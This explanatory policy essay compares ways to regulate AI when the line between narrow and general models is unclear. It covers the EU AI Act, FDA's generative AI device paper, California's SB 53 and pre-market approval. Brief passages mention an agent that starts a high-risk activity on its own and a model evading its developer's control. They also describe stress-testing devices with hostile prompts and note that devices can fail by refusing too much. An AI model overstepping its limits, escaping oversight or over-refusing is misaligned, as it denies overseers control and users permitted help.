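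The retailer's case depends on a different line, the point at which a general assistant acquires a high-risk purpose. CERRE finds this point unclear when a company gives all its staff an assistant and the human resources department uses it to summarise CVs. Staff might then ask it to compare the candidates' degrees and experience, although they still rank the candidates themselves. If the threshold is low, thousands of ordinary employers could become providers of high-risk systems, which CERRE considers disproportionate. (Apple and Microsoft, which sell AI products, supported the series that includes the paper, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.)

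This line is still easier to enforce than one based on counting tasks. An inspector can ask the retailer for its prompts, staff instructions and shortlists, and find out whether managers followed the assistant's ranking. The jury in the Facteau trial considered similar questions about what a particular company did. The draft guidelines also close a loophole for companies that split a hiring process among several small models. According to Secure Privacy, the models still count as one system if together they influence the decision.

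The approach works less well when no company decides on the new use. CERRE gives the example of an AI agent with access to an organisation's software that begins a high-risk activity on its own. Article 25 gives a provider's duties to whoever changed the purpose, and in that case there may be nobody. Private users are a more common example. The Act doesn't impose deployers' duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons, and when someone asks ChatGPT about a lump in their neck, there is no employer or hospital involved to take on a provider's duties. Unless the assistant already counts as a medical device or another high-risk system, the remaining duties are mainly those for models and for transparency.

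The rules for general-purpose models don't fill that gap. In an earlier paper on technological neutrality, CERRE noted that developers of models without systemic risk have no post-release duties comparable to the monitoring and incident reporting required for high-risk systems. They also don't have to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models.

In 2026, Parliament and the Council went beyond intended purpose for one kind of harm. Since 2 December, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this, as well as systems whose design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore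 can't avoid the ban just because it intended other uses. Legislators could write this rule because they could name the forbidden output and regulators can test for it. "Harmful medical advice" would be much harder to test for, because whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts about the patient that the regulator doesn't have.

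## What could regulators use in place of the line between narrow and general?

Regulators could base a product's duties on what it does, the field people use it in, its dangerous abilities, the size of its developer or the purpose it was trained for. They could also require approval before sale. Legislators can write most of these rules without first defining generality. But someone tends to have to judge a product's breadth later, when deciding how much to test or which software to leave out of the rules.

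| Basis for the duty | What triggers it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function and consequence | Advice or action that could hurt someone if it is wrong | A product regulator, from test results and real outputs |
| Application | Use in a regulated field, such as lending | The regulator for that field, from the user's records |
| Dangerous capability | An ability such as helping to make a biological weapon | Specialist evaluators with access to the model |
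| Company size | Revenue or research spending | Auditors |
| Training purpose | Reuse of a model for something else | A data protection authority, if it can trace the model |
| Approval before sale | An attempt to sell the product | The approving agency, from trials it has required |

### The FDA's risk grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices describes a detailed way to regulate by function. The paper is not policy, and the FDA says it sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit.

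FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts. At the low end, software gives information without telling anyone what to do, for example by calculating a person's risk of heart disease. Further along, it directs someone towards an action, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts entirely by itself. The other axis is how badly someone could be hurt by relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives these examples from the paper:

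| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises someone | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Says whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

Neither axis measures breadth. UpDoc's narrow insulin software would rank high, while a general assistant that only explained medical terms would rank low. A company couldn't lower its product's rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction, because FDA would judge what the output tells the user to do.

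A chatbot can move along the grid during a conversation, from explaining a drug to telling the user to stop taking it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA thinks informing and directing may be two ends of a continuum. An evaluator would therefore have to test whole conversations as well as single questions.

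The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a product on them. It worries that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to much stricter requirements, and that companies would then design products to avoid those requirements instead of to reduce risks. Covington adds that FDA hasn't explained how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

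These complaints are fair, but FDA could answer many of them with worked examples, as it did for decision support software. Examples should help more here than with generality, because a reviewer can read an output and see whether it tells a patient to do something.

The Chamber also objects to treating software for patients as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for an appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is sensible, but a patient may act on the first tool's output without waiting for the appointment.

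A larger gap is that the grid ranks only medical devices, and FDA has not decided which chatbots are devices. Regulators would therefore still need intended use to determine who has duties before they could use the grid to set how strict those duties are.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a trigger for FDA review that would address this gap for mental health. According to Medical Economics, the AMA wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, with FDA review for any tool that does either. A disclaimer would not be enough to avoid review. The rule would apply to both general and specialised chatbots. But a general chatbot might diagnose or treat a user in one conversation out of thousands, so Congress or FDA would still have to decide how often this must happen to trigger review, and whether FDA should then review the whole product.

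### Testing a device like a trainee doctor

Medical schools can't watch a student treat every disease, so they test a sample of the student's knowledge and skills, then supervise the student's work with patients.

FDA is considering a version of this for software, since evaluators can't test every possible conversation either. In the first stage, evaluators would run large numbers of tests on the finished product, set up as customers will use it, and not on the foundation model alone. The paper lists ten elements to test, in four groups:

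| Group | What evaluators would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, useful follow-up questions, correct calculations and clear communication |
| Generalizability | Consistent answers when the wording changes, and equal performance for different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

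The second stage would test the device under conditions closer to real care. A company could run it on past cases, run it silently alongside doctors, try it with actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study, which FDA would not require for every device. If a question has no single correct answer, evaluators could compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. The EU AI Act has no such comparison for deciding whether a model performs tasks "competently".

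The most useful part for regulation by intended use is the test of whether the device stays in scope. Evaluators would try to lead it outside its permitted use with hostile prompts, emotional pressure and long conversations. The device could also fail by refusing too much. But the company must first state a scope, and a product offered for "any health question" leaves evaluators very little to test outside that scope.

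The comparison with doctors has limits. Someone who passes a medical exam usually also has abilities that the exam takes for granted. Kelly and colleagues found that leading AI models often solved three variants of an easy problem every time but made errors on the fourth. A good score on a sample of questions is therefore probably weaker evidence about a model's other answers than about a doctor's.

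Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises a more practical problem. A company has to know what performance is acceptable before it can test for it, and the paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz also thinks the two stages are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation, so the new names may confuse people.

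The Chamber would rather drop "competency" and test the particular tasks a device is meant to perform, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. That suits a product with a short list of tasks. For software that offers something like a family doctor's service, the list would be very long, and FDA would have to decide how much of medicine to sample. It would then be judging generality again, this time as breadth within medicine. Even so, a mistake would matter less than under a law whose scope depends on generality, because it would make the examination too long or too short but wouldn't remove the product from regulation.

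### Monitoring after sale

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored the product more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the original tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. It would also have to notice when a supplier changed the foundation model.

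Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. (Innolitics helps companies develop such products and get them cleared, so it would benefit if more of them reached the market.)

Monitoring works much better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose a health chatbot has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000. If clinicians review 1,000 random conversations each month, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous one in the first month. The chance rises to about 70% after a year, but by then there have been around 1,200 dangerous conversations. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on conversations about doses or chest pain. Even so, FDA would be unwise to accept monitoring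 in place of testing for the most dangerous errors before sale.

FDA may not have the power to make this trade on its own, and its discussion paper leaves that question open. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale fit existing processes, but the ideas for monitoring may require new authority. Lenz also notes that older FDA guidance allows evidence gathered after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

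Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, states license doctors, so a federal examination for software that does a doctor's work could lead both federal and state regulators to claim authority over it.

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. They are right about testing the software, but the hospital is often the only party that learns what happened to the patient, and a developer can't monitor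 harm properly without that information.

Much the same dispute arose earlier, when FDA asked how to monitor AI devices in use. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. On generative AI, Al-Faruque reported in January 2025, in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, that the device lobby AdvaMed considered FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency's pathways needed updating.

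FDA has suggested voluntary, confidential files that would help its reviewers examine products built on another company's model. A file might cover the model's training data, its known failures in health care, its guardrails and the developer's promises to give notice of updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

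FDA wouldn't need to classify the model as narrow or general. But it acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

### Rules for each application

Laws already cover most fields where an AI error can hurt someone. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether it uses a general assistant, a small scoring model or a clerk. Wang and colleagues would build on these laws by regulating uses and their effects instead of the technical features of models.

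A general model's uses raise such different concerns that a rule for the model has to leave out the details that cause them. It relies mostly on technical properties such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues conclude that such rules are often "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They think lawmakers should use these properties as proxies only sparingly, after weighing the risks, benefits and alternatives.

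The EU requires documentation for a model and a summary of its training data, but a bank can't tell from these whether the model treats two similar loan applicants alike. A banking regulator can check by asking the bank for its lending decisions and comparing them.

Regulating by application would still leave a gap where private users consult a chatbot directly. The developer of a general model might also face a dozen regulators with conflicting demands. Breadth would still matter, because each regulated field a product enters would add another regulator and set of rules, but nobody would have to set a threshold for it.

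Defenders of rules for models reply that some hazards don't depend on the permitted application. Someone could seek help with a biological weapon from a model registered for other uses. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the original product's safeguards. A single fault in a model can also affect hundreds of products built on it.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to strengthen constraints along the whole "risk chain", meaning everything that has to happen before a use causes harm. For a biological weapon, that could include controls on laboratories and materials as well as on software. This is good advice, because a lawmaker who concentrates on the model may neglect a cheaper safeguard elsewhere. But there is still a case for securing the model, since constraints further along the chain can fail too. Rules for applications seem the better choice for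 ordinary harms such as unfair lending, while developers need to have duties to prevent the theft of model weights and help with weapons.

### Dangerous capabilities

A law could attach those duties to dangerous abilities, as California's SB 53 partly does. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish how they assess their models for these risks.

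Regulators could instead consider whether a model has dangerous abilities. This is closer to what lawmakers fear than the number of tasks a model can do, but it is hard to check. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may have it too, if the evaluators used the wrong prompts or tools. Someone who downloads an open model can also train it further after the test. Under SB 53, developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model's abilities are dangerous.

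Capability rules also miss harm that happens to one person at a time. If a chatbot gave bad insulin advice to a thousand people in separate conversations, it could injure far more than 50 of them without meeting the statute's definition of a catastrophe. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave out such injuries, but it then can't replace medical regulation.

Current laws also reintroduce generality as a condition. SB 53 applies to foundation models, which it defines partly by "generality of output". The EU applies its systemic-risk rules, including their 10²⁵ FLOP presumption, only to general-purpose models. A protein model that could help someone design a toxin might be too specialised for either law to cover. If the aim is to prevent a particular danger, requiring generality is hard to justify. A legislator could remove that requirement and apply the rule to any model with a specified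 dangerous ability.

### Large developers

Lawmakers can also regulate the company. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and propose making the developer, instead of the individual model, the main target of frontier AI rules. They suggest spending on AI research and development could trigger those rules.

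The argument for regulating the company is that many risks come from how it operates. It may store model weights carelessly, use an unreleased model internally or ignore warnings from its staff. A rule that takes effect when one model passes a threshold can miss all of this. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls and reserves as well as its individual loans.

Auditors can check revenue and spending far more easily than the breadth of a model. Counting affiliates, as California does, also makes it harder for a company to escape the rule by splitting itself up. But a company's size is a poor guide to what its product does. A small firm could adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro into a risky medical chatbot and stay far below any sensible spending threshold, so the rule would have to be used together with product law.

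A law based on AI spending also needs to describe which companies it covers. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software, and a drug company may spend heavily on models of proteins. If the law counts all AI spending, it includes both companies, and if it counts only spending on general AI, someone has to define general AI. The definition matters less here than in a law that covers thousands of products, because a regulator could examine a few dozen large companies individually.

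### Holding a model to the purpose it was trained for

Under European data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for one stated purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue for extending this principle to trained models.

They are concerned that a model can carry information from one setting into another even after its developer has deleted the training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect depression from recordings of patients' voices, with the patients' consent. An insurer then obtains the model and runs it on people who call for a quote. The insurer doesn't need the patients' recordings to do this, and the callers took no part in the research. A limit on the model's purpose would prohibit the insurer's use, even if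 the model contained no personal data about the patients.

The duty would begin when a developer trained the model and would pass to later users with the model. A purpose limit would be stricter than the intended-purpose rules in the EU AI Act. Article 25 lets a company give a system a new high-risk purpose if the company accepts a provider's duties, whereas a purpose limit could make that new use unlawful however careful the company was.

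To enforce the limit, an authority would need a record of each model's original purpose and of everyone who received the model. That is feasible for a hospital's model, which few people have, but much harder once a model's weights are on the internet. The limit would also do nothing about a model whose original purpose was harmful, and it could block a beneficial reuse that nobody had thought of during training.

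For a general model, the proposal has the same problem that "cutting soft tissue" posed for lasers. If the developer states the purpose as "processing language", almost every later use complies. If the law requires a narrower purpose, it may effectively prohibit general models. Some people would welcome such a ban, but lawmakers should debate it openly rather than impose it through a record-keeping rule. The proposal is most useful for specialised models trained on sensitive data, which a law aimed only at general AI would not cover.

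### Approval before sale

Under all the rules discussed so far, a company might be allowed to sell first and answer for the results later. The FDA must approve new drugs and the riskiest medical devices before they can be sold. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) that governments should regulate foundation models in a similar way.

The argument is that a developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does, but has little reason to look for faults that could delay a launch. Requiring evidence of safety before the model can be sold gives the developer a reason to produce that evidence and lets the regulator see it. The institute also favoured checks at several stages, including after release, because a model and its uses keep changing.

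Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They found that it fits poorly in four ways:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose. An AI product may be a model, one of its updates or an app built on it, and approving one doesn't settle the safety of the others.
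- **The harms are deeply uncertain.** A drug trial can measure deaths or tumour growth. For some of the harms people fear from AI, nobody knows the probabilities or can even list the outcomes.
- **The risks can spread.** A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but someone can copy a model or use it to attack people who never chose to use it.
- **Many parties share the work.** One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the product, so it isn't obvious who should apply for approval.

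A rule that applied only at the point of sale would also come too late for some risks. A drug in a locked laboratory harms few people, but a thief could steal a model before its release, or its developer could use it internally for months. Regulators could require approval before training instead, but they would then have no finished model to test.

Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility that approval could work, but thought governments could first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. The recent proposals in medicine make some progress on the first and last of their four problems. FDA's discussion paper proposes evaluating the finished device as customers will use it, which defines the product, and leaving its manufacturer responsible for the evidence.

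FDA also cites two 2026 proposals for licensing clinical AI the way doctors are licensed, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel and the other by Patel and Blumenthal. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's summary of two recent studies, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current device rules. The studies proposed examinations, supervised practice and repeated evaluation instead. Such a licence would be provisional, so the regulator could begin with a few supervised uses and allow more as evidence accumulated.

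This would suit a medical chatbot better than a frontier model. Evaluators can compare the chatbot's advice with a clinician's, and a hospital can supervise the software's first months of work. No profession's ordinary practice could serve as the standard for everything GPT-6.2 Astra does, and no supervisor could watch all its uses.

A government that requires approval must also decide which products need it. It could require approval for software that gives high-risk medical advice, for models with a specified dangerous ability or for every model from a large developer. If it required approval for "general-purpose AI", it would again have to define the line between narrow and general, and a developer whose product counted as general would be unable to sell it without approval.
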